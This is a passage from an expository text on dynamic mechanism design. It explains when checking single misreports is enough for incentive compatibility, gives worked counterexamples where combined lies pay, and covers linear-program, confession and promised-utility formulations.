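**Payoffs that do not depend on past types.** Suppose unsold coffee beans keep for a month. An owner who took a large delivery when June demand was low starts July with leftover stock. An honest owner who took the same delivery sold everything, so a July delivery is worth more to her, and the two may prefer different reports. The designer can fix this by redefining the type if the past matters only through one number and that number follows a Markov process. She then asks owners to report that number.

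**Markov transitions.** If July demand depended on May demand as well as June demand, an owner who had lied about May would expect different July demand from an owner who had truthfully made the same May report, even if both had the same June demand.

Checking one misreport at a time can still be enough when past allocations affect future types, because an agent who has misreported and her honest counterpart have received the same allocations. In an auction studied by Pavan and colleagues, bidders learn what a good is worth to them by using it, so a bidder's valuation changes only after a period in which she wins. The likely size of the change depends on how often she has won before. A bidder who won by exaggerating has learned as much as a counterpart who made the same report truthfully.

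Whether it is enough to check single misreports also depends on how the designer asks for the type. Suppose a café used 12 sacks in June but reported 10, and then needs 13 in July. If the roaster asks for July's total, the owner can simply say 13. If the roaster asks for the change since June, the honest answer is +1, from which the roaster would infer a total of 11, so the owner would rather answer +3. The roaster learns the same thing from an honest owner either way, but the second question makes the June type relevant again in July. Pavan and colleagues warn about this because theorists often describe types as a starting value followed by independent shocks. Types can always be described this way, but doing so can destroy the Markov property, and then checking single misreports is no longer enough.

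**Independent types.** With several agents, the honest counterpart must also have the same beliefs about the other agents as the one who misreported. Suppose the roaster supplies two cafés on the same street, and June demand is equally likely to be high or low and is the same at both cafés 90% of the time. An owner who had low demand but reported "high" believes the other café had high demand with probability 0.1, while her honest counterpart, who had high demand, believes this with probability 0.9. If July prices depend on the other café's reports, the two owners expect different prices.

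Pavan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents' new types are independent of each other and that each agent's type depends only on her own past types and on allocations she has seen. An agent may learn something about the others from her reports and allocations, but her true past types give her no further information about them. Pavan and colleagues also assume she always believes the others have been truthful. With a continuum of types, every particular history has probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot guarantee this belief.

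**Truth at impossible types.** The test has to include honest counterparts even when they could never exist. In the ticket example, a leisure traveller may claim to be travelling on business and then value the trip at $50. Her honest counterpart is a business traveller who values the trip at $50, which no business traveller could.

The version of the menu that treated her report of 50 as a refund claim fails here, so it was not strongly truthful even though types followed a Markov process. Pavan and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring on-path truthful agents to report every current type honestly, including types that had zero probability.

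With infinitely many periods, the backward argument has no last period to start from. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Mechanism Design"*, prove that if payoffs cannot grow too fast, an endless plan of lies can be cut short with little loss. Suppose the café owner discounts each month by a factor of 0.9 and never has more than $100 a month at stake. Counting months from zero, the discounted total at stake from month T onwards is at most 100 × 0.9^T/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000 × 0.9^T. If an endless plan gained her $10, she could follow it for 51 months, then return to the truth and give up less than $5. This finite plan of lies would still gain her more than $5, but the backward argument has already ruled out any gain from a finite plan.

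Types and payments may have no fixed upper limit, so Pavan and colleagues restrict how fast they can grow. They require φδ < 1, where φ is the per-period growth factor for the expected size of an agent's type and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the expected size can grow by up to about 11% per period. They also limit what a dishonest agent could collect in the distant future. They don't have to limit fines, because an agent loses nothing by abandoning a plan that would have led to large fines.

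### Outside Markov environments

Pavan and colleagues use a two-period example to show how strong truthfulness can fail without the Markov property. A buyer's value for a good is the product of her two types. Each type here is 1 or 2, instead of the fractions used in the original example. The seller delivers the good at a price of 3 if the buyer reports 2 both times, and otherwise there is no trade.

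A buyer whose types are both 2 gains 1 by telling the truth. Any other buyer values the good at 2 at most, so she cannot gain by lying to get it at a price of 3. But suppose a buyer's first type was 1, she reported 2, and her second type is 2. If she now reports truthfully, she pays 3 for a good worth 2 to her, so she would rather lie again and pay nothing.

The direct mechanism cannot treat her differently from a buyer whose types are both 2, because both buyers sent the same first report and have the same second type. Therefore, no direct mechanism with these outcomes and payments is strongly truthful. Townsend's longer reports would let her correct the first lie.

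The Markov property is sufficient for the shortcut but not necessary. Pavan and colleagues describe settings where types such as demand can depend on many earlier months, but each month's terms depend only on the first report and the current one. Payoffs add up across months, and deliveries do not affect later demand. After the first month, the owner therefore chooses the best terms available for the current month. If the terms make truthful reporting her best choice at each level of current demand, her past types and lies do not matter. The designer then only has to check first-month lies followed by truthful reports.

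### Adding hidden actions

*Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard* (Kwon, 2017) studies agents whose actions nobody else sees. Outcomes depend on these actions and on a *state*, such as the quality of a product, which the agent may or may not observe.

Kwon defines an *on-path single deviation* as a deviation in one period after which the agent does what the designer expects. If the designer collects reports and recommends actions, the agent is honest and obedient in every later period. Papers on contracts often call this a one-shot deviation, but in the one-shot deviation principle the agent returns to her own strategy, which may differ from what the designer expects once she has deviated. Doing what the designer expects could then mean departing from her own strategy in every remaining period.

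The difference matters when an agent's past actions give her private information. Suppose a worker produces a good product with probability 0.8 if she makes an effort in June and 0.4 if she shirks. Nobody can see whether the product is good. In July, effort costs her $30 and raises her expected bonus by $50 if the product is good, but does not raise it if the product is bad.

After working in June, she values July effort at 0.8 × 50 = $40, so she works. After shirking, she values it at only $20, so she gains $10 by shirking again. The employer does not know this and still expects her to work. If shirking in June and working in July would lose her $5 overall, shirking in both months would gain her $5. Kwon's on-path single deviation constraints would not rule out shirking in both months.

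#### When the agent sees the state

The problem disappears if the worker can see the quality of the product at the start of July and report it. The employer can then ask her to work only if the product is good. Working gains her 50 − 30 = $20 if it is good and loses her $30 if it is bad. These amounts don't depend on what she did in June, because her June effort affects her July payoff only through the product's quality, which she now knows.

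Kwon proves that it is enough to check single on-path deviations if agents observe the state every period and the environment is Markov. In this environment, outcomes can depend on the current state and actions, and the next state can depend on the current state, actions, outcome and allocation.

Kwon also states a more general version, in which outcomes and future states can depend directly on past states. This version is too general if an agent reports only the current state. If a project's success depended on its quality in both June and July, a worker who had lied about June would be in much the same position as the buyer whose value was the product of her two types, and she might want to lie again. The argument holds for a single agent if, apart from its effect on the current state, the past matters only through outcomes and allocations that everyone can see, which is how Kwon describes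 the result when discussing it.

As an application, Kwon adapts a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm knows its own quality and secretly invests in it. In each period, a shock occurs with probability λ. If it does, the firm's new quality is high with probability a, where a is its investment, at a cost of c per unit. Let Δ be what the firm expects to gain from having high quality instead of low quality. It will not switch from a to another level a′ if:

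(a − a′)(λΔ − c) ≥ 0

If λ = 0.2 and c = 3, the firm invests as much as it can when Δ is above 15 and nothing when Δ is below 15. This condition is the same for firms of high and low quality, so the designer gains nothing by asking the firm about its quality. The condition also does not depend on past investment.

#### When shirking makes the agent more optimistic

Checking on-path single deviations can also be enough when nobody sees the state. Suppose a researcher is testing an idea that has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is, a month's work succeeds with probability 1/2. She earns a $72 bonus for success, and a month's effort costs her $10.

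If she works in June without success, the chance that the idea is feasible falls to 1/3. Her expected bonus from July effort is 1/3 × 1/2 × 72 = $12, so she gains $2 by working. If she secretly shirked in June, she learns nothing from the lack of success and the chance remains 1/2. Her expected bonus from July effort is $18, so she gains $8 by working. In that case the employer is too pessimistic about the idea, but is still right to expect her to work in July. The designer can therefore calculate the full benefit of shirking in June by assuming that she works in July.

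Kwon's general condition has the same structure. The environment is Markov, and the agent receives no private signals and can deviate only downwards, for example by working less. A deviation must leave the agent more optimistic about the state than the designer is, and effort must be worth more to her in better states. In the product example, by contrast, shirking made the worker more pessimistic, so a first deviation encouraged a second.

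According to Kwon, many existing models of experimentation and career concerns satisfy this condition. But the condition depends on the agent's future payoffs under the contract, so a designer cannot verify it in advance. She has to find the best contract considering only on-path single deviations, then check that the condition holds.

#### The stronger constraint

If neither condition holds, the designer has to consider deviations over several periods. Kwon's *dynamic* constraint does this without requiring her to work out what an agent would choose to do after deviating. For any plan of deviations, let Lₙ be what the agent loses by deviating in period n and conforming afterwards. After every history in which she has been honest and obedient up to period t, the constraint requires:

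E[Lₜ + δLₜ₊₁ + δ²Lₜ₊₂ + …] ≥ 0

The expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, including what she knows from her earlier deviations. In the product example, without discounting, shirking in June costs the worker $5. Shirking in July would cost an honest worker $10, but it earns $10 for one who shirked in June. The losses from shirking in both months sum to 5 − 10 = −5, so the contract violates the constraint.

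The dynamic constraint is always necessary. Kwon shows that it is also sufficient if payoffs in the distant future have a negligible effect on the total, or if the designer has limited commitment. But it must hold for every possible plan of deviations, so checking it takes much more work than checking one misreport at a time.

### Agents who can leave

The test needs one change if an agent can end the contract early. Suppose an owner with low demand would gain $5 a month by reporting honestly, or $10 over two months. If she reports "high" in June, she gains $20 from an introductory discount but faces July terms that lose her $25 whatever she then reports. The lie would lose her $5 overall if she had to stay, but it gains her $20 if she can leave at the end of June. When checking each lie, the designer therefore has to assume that she will leave at the time that is best for her. A cancellation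 fee of more than $10 would make honesty the better choice here.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option*, study this problem with one agent and a finite number of periods. In each period, the agent learns her type, sends a report and decides whether to stay. If she leaves, she receives a final payment based on her reports, plus an amount or minus a fee that depends only on the date. She can combine lying with leaving in three ways:

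- She can misreport and leave at once.
- She can misreport, stay, and perhaps misreport again.
- She can be honest now and misreport later.

Zhang and Zhu prove that it is still enough to check single misreports in a Markov environment, provided that the agent chooses the best time to leave whether she is honest or lies. An agent who lied and her honest counterpart would receive the same final payment if they left now and expect the same payoffs if they stay, so they want to leave at the same time. The backward argument therefore still holds when each period's payoff is replaced by the larger of the payoffs from leaving and staying.

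Zhang and Zhu then split the test into two conditions. The agent must not gain by misreporting when she is about to leave, and she must not gain by it when she is going to stay. If both conditions hold, the combined test holds too. Zhang and Zhu describe the two versions as equivalent, but the separate conditions are stricter. Suppose an honest agent would get 10 by leaving and 4 by staying, while a dishonest one would get 8 by leaving and 6 by staying. Honesty is optimal because 10 is the highest of the four payoffs, yet the condition for staying fails. A designer who imposes both conditions may therefore reject some mechanisms that would have worked.

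## Examples where each single lie fails but several together pay

A contract can pass the single-misreport test and still reward an agent who lies more than once. If she considers two lies, her total gain has three parts:

gain from both lies = gain from the first alone + gain from the second alone + interaction

The test checks that neither of the first two parts is positive. It leaves out the interaction, which is positive when telling one lie makes the other more worthwhile. In a Markov environment, the honest-counterpart argument shows that the interaction cannot outweigh the losses from the separate lies. Each example here violates an assumption of that argument.

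Kwon describes the usual cause, which is that neither the agent's current state nor her belief about it summarises her private history. Testing single lies is then not enough in general. The test can also fail when a type never changes, but for a different reason.

### Payoffs that depend on an old type

A travel firm offers two holidays. A customer who reports H gets a week in a hotel. A customer who reports L gets a flexible holiday. A month later she reports her mood, l or h, and the firm sends her to a lake or to the hills. Both moods are equally likely, whatever her first type. A true H loves lakes in any mood, while a true L likes whichever place suits her mood:

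| First report | Second report | Payoff of a true H | Payoff of a true L |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Either | 3 | 0 |
| L | l (lake) | 4 | 1 in mood l, 0 in mood h |
| L | h (hills) | 0 | 0 in mood l, 1 in mood h |

The expected payoffs from the main plans are:

| Plan | True H | True L |
|---|---|---|
| Honest both times | 3 | 1 |
| Lie about the first type only | 2 | 0 |
| Lie about the mood only | 3 | 0 |
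| Lie about the first type, then always say l | **4** | 0 |

No single misreport is profitable, but a true H gains 1 by claiming to be L and then always asking for the lake. The first lie alone lowers her payoff by 1 and the second alone leaves it unchanged, so together they yield 2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

The types here are independent, so they are trivially Markov, but the example violates the assumption that past types don't affect later payoffs. Suppose two customers, a true L and a true H, both reported L and are now in mood h. The true L gets 1 by saying h and 0 by saying l, whereas the true H gets 0 by saying h and 4 by saying l. The single-misreport test checks only the true L, so it misses the true H's gain from also lying about mood. Kwon (2019), in *Dynamic IC and dynamic programming*, notes that checking one deviation at a time can fail even if the agent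 sees the state every period, as long as past states or actions still matter.

An agent who wants to lie again after a first lie does not necessarily gain from the two lies together. In the example from Pavan and colleagues, a buyer's value is the product of her two types. A buyer whose first type is 1 but who reported 2 would lie again to avoid paying 3 for a good worth 2. The two lies together give her a payoff of zero, the same as honest reporting.

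A small change makes the pair of lies profitable. Suppose the second type is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the seller gives a gift worth 0.25 to anyone whose first report is 2. If a buyer with first type 1 reports 2 and is then honest, she expects 0.25 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. If she lies again whenever her second type is 2, she keeps the full 0.25. No single lie is profitable with any gift up to 0.5, but the two lies together are profitable with any positive gift.

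### A type that never changes

Suppose an agent is either L or H and stays the same for two months. She receives 3 if she reports L twice and 2 if she reports H twice, and she loses 10 if her reports differ. Her true type does not affect these amounts. A true H has four options:

| Reports | Number of lies | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0 | 2 |
| L, H | 1 | −10 |
| H, L | 1 | −10 |
| L, L | 2 | **3** |

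Each lie alone lowers her payoff by 12, but the second lie removes the mismatch created by the first. This interaction adds 25, so the two lies together raise her payoff by 1.

This environment is Markov, since the current type predicts the next one perfectly and past types do not affect payoffs. As in the ticket example, the problem comes from an honest counterpart who cannot exist, here someone who really was L last month and is now H. If the designer includes her in the test, the contract fails, because she would lose 10 by reporting honestly and get 3 by repeating L.

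Pavan and colleagues can require honesty from such impossible types because their model defines the probabilities of future types after every history, even impossible ones. Kwon's 2017 theorem for Markov environments where agents see the state does not explicitly exclude constant types, so it seems to need the same requirement. The 2019 paper more cautiously says that a designer cannot rule out multi-period deviations in advance if a private state never changes.

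If the type is constant and the penalty for mismatches is large enough, a contract passes the single-misreport test no matter how much the agent gains by lying every time. This contract would still pass if L, L paid 300 instead of 3. In a longer relationship, checking pairs of lies would not be enough either. If the same agent reported for three months and any mismatch still cost her 10, a true H would lose by lying once or twice and gain only by lying all three times.

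Joint lies can also pay when there is a continuum of types. In a footnote, Pavan and colleagues describe a buyer whose value lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both periods. She gets the good at a price of 0.5 if her two reports agree and are at least 0.5. This rule is incentive compatible because nobody with a value below 0.5 wants to pay 0.5. If the seller cuts the price to 0.3 but still requires reports of at least 0.5, a buyer with value 0.4 gets nothing from honesty or from any single lie, but she gains 0.1 by reporting 0.6 twice.

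#### When the type can change

If the type in the two-month contract stays the same with probability 0.9, an honest agent who starts as H now expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, because she pays the penalty whenever her type changes.

A single-period check now detects the problem. An agent who honestly reported H and has since become L loses 10 if she reports L and gets 2 if she repeats H, so this single misreport gains her 12.

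Expected payoffs at the start can hide this gain, as they do here for an agent who starts as H:

| Probability that the type stays the same | Honest both times | Honest first, then H whatever happens | L both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 1.988 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When the type stays the same with probability 0.999, the single misreport still gains 12 after a change of type, but changes are so rare that its expected gain at the start is only 0.012. A designer who ignored single misreports with expected gains below 0.05 at the start would accept the contract, even though an agent who reported L both times would gain 1.012.

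### Types with a longer memory

Suppose the café's July demand depends on its May demand. It is high with probability 0.9 after a high May and 0.1 after a low May, whatever happened in June. June demand is high or low with equal odds. The roaster offers these terms:

- An owner who reports "high" in May gets a large delivery that month. She gains $35 from it if demand is really high and $5 if it is low. She gets nothing in June or July.
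- An owner who reports "low" in May gets nothing that month. In June she gets a delivery to match her June report, and gains $10 if it suits her true demand and nothing otherwise.
- If she reports "low" in both May and June, she also gets a free delivery in July, worth $40 to her if July demand is high and nothing if it is low.

The free delivery therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × 40 = $4 for an owner whose May demand was low, and $36 for one whose May demand was high.

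| Plan | Owner with high May demand | Owner with low May demand |
|---|---|---|
| Honest both times | $35 | (14 + 10)/2 = $12 |
| Lie in May only | (46 + 10)/2 = $28 | $5 |
| Lie in June only | $35 | (0 + 4)/2 = $2 |
| Lie in May, then always say "low" | **(46 + 36)/2 = $41** | $5 |

Each month's payoff depends only on that month's demand, so the assumption this example violates is that types are Markov. The failure appears in June, when two owners who both reported "low" in May have high demand but different preferences. The one who was honest prefers a suitable delivery worth $10 to a free July delivery worth $4 to her. The one who lied prefers the free delivery because she knows that July demand will probably be high.

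If the roaster gave the free July delivery to everyone who reported "low" in May, an owner with high May demand could lie once and expect $10 + $36 = $46, and the single-misreport test would detect the problem. The test misses the problem in the original contract because she has to lie again in June to be sure of the free delivery.

A *second-order autoregression* has the same kind of memory. Suppose demand in sacks is half of last month's demand, plus 0.3 times demand two months ago, plus a random shock. An extra sack in May then raises expected July demand by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55 sacks. Pavan and colleagues calculate such effects by adding up the contributions of all the paths from the earlier type to the later one. Here the path through June demand contributes 0.25, and the direct path from May to July contributes 0.3.

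The roaster learns about the first path from an honest June report, but not about the second. Suppose the owner used 20 sacks in May but reported 10. Even if she is honest in June, the roaster's July forecast is 0.3 × 10 = 3 sacks too low, while hers is correct. If she is also honest in July, the roaster's August forecast is correct again, because it depends only on June and July. In a first-order autoregression, where only last month's demand matters, one honest report would correct the forecast.

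A better forecast helps the owner only if her current report affects her later terms. In the settings from Pavan and colleagues where current reports do not affect later terms, telling the truth after the first period would be best for an agent even if she could see all her own future types and everyone else's.

### Clues about other people's types

The two cafés on the same street, introduced earlier, have the same June demand 90% of the time. Neither owner learns the other's report before the end of July. July demand at the first café is high or low with equal odds, and the owner can infer nothing about the other café from it.

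The roaster wants to charge the first owner more when her June demand is high, and uses a bet on her neighbour's report to stop her from claiming that it is low:

- If she reports "high" in June, she gains $3 if this is true and loses $5 if it is false. She has no further dealings with the roaster.
- If she reports "low" in June, she gets a July delivery to match her July report. She gains $10 if it suits her true demand and nothing otherwise.
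- If she reports "low" in both months, she also has to take the bet. She receives $3 if her neighbour reported "low" in June and pays $27 if her neighbour reported "high".

If her June demand was low, the bet is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = $0 to her. If it was high, she expects to lose 0.9 × 27 − 0.1 × 3 = $24.

| Plan | Owner with high June demand | Owner with low June demand |
|---|---|---|
| Honest both times | $3 | $10 |
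| Lie in June only | (−14 + 10)/2 = −$2 | −$5 |
| Lie in July only | $3 | $0 |
| Lie in June, then always say "high" | **(0 + 10)/2 = $5** | −$5 |

The bet would deter the June lie if the owner were honest in July. But she can avoid the bet by reporting "high" in July, even though she then gets an unsuitable delivery half the time. This example violates the assumption that agents' types are independent of each other, since the bet looks worse to an owner who lied than to an honest one.

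Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean introduced mechanisms based on such bets for a single round of reports. An honest agent expects to break even on her bet, while a liar expects to lose, so the designer can often learn everyone's type without leaving the agents any profit. Pavan and colleagues assume independent types to rule this out.

Liu (2018), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, warns that applying Crémer and McLean's mechanism separately in each period may not be incentive compatible, because agents have more opportunities to deviate. Liu studies settings such as auctions of neighbouring oil fields, where one firm's survey also contains information about the value of the other firms' licences. If information is correlated over time, payments that depend on past reports can restore the incentive to report truthfully.

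Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, look for equilibria in which players with correlated types report honestly after every history. Their main condition covers two periods together, requiring the other player's current and next states to provide enough information about a player's current and previous states. This fits the café example, where the owner can lie about both June and July, and a bet that deters only one of the lies is not enough. In some cases they also let players report the previous state again along with the current one. Their results do not cover constant types, because they assume that any state can eventually follow any other.

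Correlation can also make an agent's older types matter, even if all the agents' types together are Markov. Suppose demand at the second café never changes, and each month demand at the first café matches it with probability 0.9. After two high months, the owner of the first café believes her neighbour's demand is high with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. After a low month and then a high one, her current demand is the same, but she puts the probability at 0.5. *Revelation Principle with Persistent Correlated Types*, by Kwon (2019), makes the general point that an agent's beliefs about others can depend on her whole private history. That paper is about limited commitment, though, and does not study combinations of lies.

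Correlated types are not a problem if honesty is best for each agent whatever the other agents' types are. Athey and Segal (2013) show in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* that a designer can achieve an efficient outcome with such honest reporting if each agent's payoff does not directly depend on what the others know. They also assume that types are independent when they want the payments to balance.

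### A lie combined with hidden saving

An agent may also combine a lie with an action that nobody else sees. Suppose a worker earns either 80 or 20 this year and nothing next year. Only she knows her income. Her payoff is the sum of the square roots of her spending in each year. She can secretly save at zero interest but cannot borrow.

An insurer offers to take 16 from a customer this year and pay her 64 next year if she reports a high income. If she reports a low income, it pays her 16 this year and 36 next year. An honest high earner can therefore spend 64 each year, and an honest low earner can spend 36 each year.

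| High earner's report | Spends everything available each year | Saves 30 for next year |
|---|---|---|
| High | √64 + √64 = 16.00 | √34 + √94 = 15.53 |
| Low | √96 + √36 = 15.80 | **√66 + √66 = 16.25** |

Neither lying nor saving pays on its own. A high earner who claims a low income has a lot to spend this year and much less next year, and this imbalance is what deters her from lying. Saving removes it. (A low earner has no reason to lie. If she claimed a high income, she would get √4 + √64 = 10 instead of 12.)

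If the insurer could prevent saving, it could pay low earners 52 in total and high earners only 48. With hidden saving, a high earner can spread her spending evenly after either report, so she chooses the report with the larger total payment. In a longer scheme, her savings would also affect her later decisions, so her current income alone would no longer describe her situation. Cole and Kocherlakota (2001) studied this combination of hidden income and hidden storage.

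Saving can also undermine incentives to work hard. Kocherlakota (2004), in *Figuring out the Impact of Hidden Savings on Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, studies unemployed people whose job search and savings are both hidden. Suppose someone receives 49 this month. Next month she will have 100 to spend if she finds a job and 4 if she does not. Her payoff from spending is again the square root of the amount spent. Searching raises her chance of finding a job from 0.1 to 0.9, but the effort lowers her payoff by 6.

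| Job search | Saves nothing | Saves 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 7 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 6 = 10.20 | 9.69 |
| Does not search | 7 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.80 | **10.89** |

The threat of having only 4 to spend is enough to make her search if she cannot save. But she can save 21 this month and have 25 to spend if she is still unemployed. Saving is worthwhile only if she does not search, because if she searches she will probably have 100 to spend next month.

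Kocherlakota shows that a designer cannot always rely on conditions that rule out small changes in effort and saving. But if the cost of effort is linear, the best contract keeps the agent's consumption constant while she is unemployed and raises it to a higher constant level when she finds a job, however long she was out of work. The contract therefore does not use falling consumption to motivate her to find work.

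In related work, *Unemployment insurance and the role of self-insurance* (2002) compares economies with and without hidden saving. Insurance plans that depend on a worker's unemployment history can improve welfare significantly when workers cannot save secretly, but the gains are much smaller when they can.

### Why these examples do not contradict the revelation principle

The holiday contract and the contract with a constant type both passed the single-misreport test, but neither was incentive compatible, so the test is insufficient. Both examples are consistent with the revelation principle, because no mechanism could have produced the intended outcomes in equilibrium.

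The travel firm wanted to send every true H to the hotel. No mechanism can do this while also giving true Ls their intended holidays, because a true H could act as a true L in mood l would, go to the lake, and get 4 instead of 3.

The revelation principle still applies to what customers actually do under the firm's contract. A true H reports L and then l, and a true L reports honestly. The replacement mechanism therefore sends anyone who reports H to the lake, and lets anyone who reports L go wherever suits her mood. A true H gets 4 by being honest and cannot do better. A true L gets 1 by being honest and only 0.5 by claiming to be H, so the mechanism is incentive compatible.

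In the example with the constant type, both types report L twice, and the replacement mechanism pays 3 whatever they report. The designer wanted to pay only 2 to a true H, but no mechanism can do this while paying 3 to a true L, because a true H can always copy a true L and her type does not affect what she receives.

The same reasoning applies when the agent can save. Under the insurer's contract, high earners report a low income and save 30. Under the replacement contract, they report their true income, receive the payments meant for low earners, and follow a recommendation to save 30.

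## Writing the constraints when multi-period deviations matter

When a designer cannot rule out in advance lies that span several periods, she has to write incentive constraints that cover them. She could list every plan the agent could follow, but the list soon becomes too long for any computer to handle. Most alternatives involve calculating the highest payoff the agent could still get after lying.

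### Listing every plan

In the holiday contract from the previous section, a customer of either first type chooses one of two first reports, and then a second report for each of two moods. She therefore has 2 × 2² = 8 plans, one of which is honest. The travel firm needs 7 inequalities for each first type, or 14 in all, each requiring the honest plan to give her at least as high an expected payoff as one of the other plans. If the firm can randomise, expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities it assigns to each outcome, so it can find its best mechanism with a *linear program*, which maximises a linear objective subject to linear constraints.

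If each period had ten possible types instead of two, each first type would have 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ plans, and the firm would need about 10¹² inequalities. Kwon's dynamic constraint has the same drawback, because it must hold for every plan.

Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, avoid the list by building the agent's own calculation into the linear program, starting from the last period. For two periods, the idea is to add a variable B(θ₁, r₁, θ₂). This is the most the agent can still get if her first type was θ₁, she reported r₁, and her second type is θ₂. The program then needs two sets of inequalities:

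- B(θ₁, r₁, θ₂) must be at least her payoff from each possible second report.
- Her expected payoff from honesty in both periods must be at least her first-period payoff from reporting r₁ plus the expected value of B(θ₁, r₁, θ₂).

The program could set B higher than necessary, but that would only make the second set of inequalities harder to satisfy, so a bad mechanism would still fail. In the holiday contract, the lake is worth 4 to a true H in either mood, so B is at least 4 if she claims to be L. Honesty gives her only 3, so the contract violates the second set. With ten types in each period, the first set has 10⁴ inequalities and the second has 10². These 10,100 inequalities replace the 10¹² in the full list.

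### How hard it is to compute the best mechanism

Papadimitriou and colleagues use this method in a study of how fast a computer could find a seller's best mechanism. Their basic setting has one buyer and two items, one for sale today and the other later. The buyer knows what today's item is worth to her but has only a probability distribution for the later one. The seller can commit to future prices and knows the joint distribution of the two values, each of which can take finitely many levels. He wants to maximise expected revenue, subject to the buyer reporting truthfully and never paying more for an item than it is worth to her.

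If the seller cannot randomise, finding the best mechanism is *strongly NP-hard*. This means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, even when all the numbers in it are small. The proof takes a standard puzzle about networks, finding the largest set of points with no two directly linked, and turns it into a pricing problem. Each point becomes a type of buyer, and the seller can choose between two pairs of prices for each type. He prefers one pair, but if he charges it to two linked types, one of them will want to lie. Finding the best prices therefore requires solving the puzzle.

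This difficulty comes from choosing the prices for many types at once, not from combined lies. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that without randomisation, the seller can set both prices after the first report. If the later price also depended on a second report, every buyer who wanted the item would make whichever report led to the lowest price. The problem becomes easy again if the number of possible first-day values is fixed, or if the buyer's two values are independent.

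The seller's problem also becomes easier if he can randomise, because he can then choose probabilities instead of prices. He needs to consider only prices equal to possible values, plus zero and a price too high for anyone. Suppose an item is worth either 2 or 4, and the seller replaces a price of 3 with an equal chance of 2 or 4. A buyer with value 4 still pays 3 and gains 1 on average. A buyer with value 2 used to buy nothing, but now buys half the time at a price of 2, so the seller earns more.

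Papadimitriou and colleagues can find the best randomised mechanism for any number of days and any fixed number of buyers whose values are independent of each other. The computation time is polynomial in the number of days and the number of types. However, a type here includes a buyer's whole history of values, and the number of histories usually grows exponentially with the number of days.

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, extend the linear program to a more general problem with one agent, where the designer can take any kind of action, not just sell items, and the actions can affect the agent's later types. In their example, a research group tells its company every year whether progress was satisfactory and asks for an intern, a full-time employee or nobody, so it has six possible reports. Over 5 years it can send 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of reports, and over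 20 years about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

For any fixed number of periods, Zhang and Conitzer's program finds the best mechanism in polynomial time. When the number of periods can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the designer more than 7/8 of the best possible payoff unless P equals NP. The best rule that uses only the current report is just as hard to approximate, and it can be arbitrarily worse than a rule that uses the whole history.

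The problem is much easier if the agent cares only about the current period. She then has no reason to combine lies across periods, and the designer's rule needs to depend only on the date, the current and previous types, and the previous action. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of periods.

### Letting a liar confess

Another approach is to change what agents report. In *Information constrained insurance*, Townsend studies two people who each learn something private about their tastes at two dates. At the second date, each reports both the new information and the old, so someone who lied at the first date can correct the lie. Townsend requires honesty at the second date to be optimal whatever the person said at the first. The first-date constraint then only has to compare honesty at both dates with a lie followed by the truth.

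In the holiday contract, the single-misreport test missed that a true H can get 4 instead of 3 by claiming to be L and then always reporting mood l. Suppose the firm now asks for the first type again in the second month. It has to decide what to do with a customer who first said L and now says H. It might send her to the hotel, where she would have gone if she had been honest, or to the lake or the hills:

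| Holiday after a confession | Second month: confess or keep lying? | First month: be honest or lie and then confess? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 3 or 4: **fails** | 3 or 3: passes |
| Lake | 4 or 4: passes | 3 or 4: **fails** |
| Hills | 0 or 4: **fails** | 3 or 0: passes |

Each of the two checks covers only one lie, and one of them fails whatever the firm does. To persuade a true H who has already lied once to confess, the firm has to give her the 4 she could get by lying again. The first-month check then counts the full value of the first lie, including this 4.

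Sugaya and Wolitzky found that these longer reports do not let the designer achieve any new outcomes. Honest people never have anything to correct, so the designer can drop the repeated question and use the earlier answer. This leaves honest people's outcomes unchanged and gives liars fewer options.

With one agent, it is also easy to add confessions to an incentive compatible mechanism. The designer gives an agent who confesses the best outcome the agent could have reached by continuing to lie. The agent gains nothing from a false confession, because it leads only to outcomes that were already available. The payoff from confessing therefore equals the variable B in the linear program.

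Confession requires far fewer inequalities than a full list of plans, but the number can still be large. With ten types per period, an agent has 100 possible histories to report in the second period. The designer has to compare each history with the 99 others after each of the 10 possible first reports, which takes 100 × 99 × 10 = 99,000 inequalities. Even with two types per period, an agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories to report in the tenth period. Townsend found the computations tedious for this reason, so in a numerical example he gave one person private information at the first date and the other at the second, and nobody had to report anything again.

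### Promises and threats

In a Markov environment, a designer can avoid tracking whole histories by recording the agent's expected future payoffs under the contract. Researchers first developed this method in the 1980s for types that are independent over time. With such types, the designer needs only one number, the *promised utility*, which is the expected future payoff to an agent who has been truthful. Fernandes and Phelan (2000), in *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*, extend the method to persistent types by adding a *threat utility*, the expected future payoff under the same contract to an agent who lied about an earlier type.

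Suppose there are two types, H and L, and the agent made a report last period. The designer starts the current period with two numbers, the promised utility V and the threat utility Z, and chooses the following for each possible report r:

- x(r) is the current outcome, including any payment.
- V(r) is the promised utility from next period on.
- Z(r) is the threat utility from next period on, for an agent who reports r but is the other type.

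Let u(x, θ) be type θ's current payoff from outcome x, and let δ be the discount factor. The current type is H with probability p if last period's report was true and with probability q if it was false. An honest agent of type H gets A(H) = u(x(H), H) + δV(H), and an honest agent of type L gets A(L) = u(x(L), L) + δV(L). The contract must satisfy three kinds of constraint.

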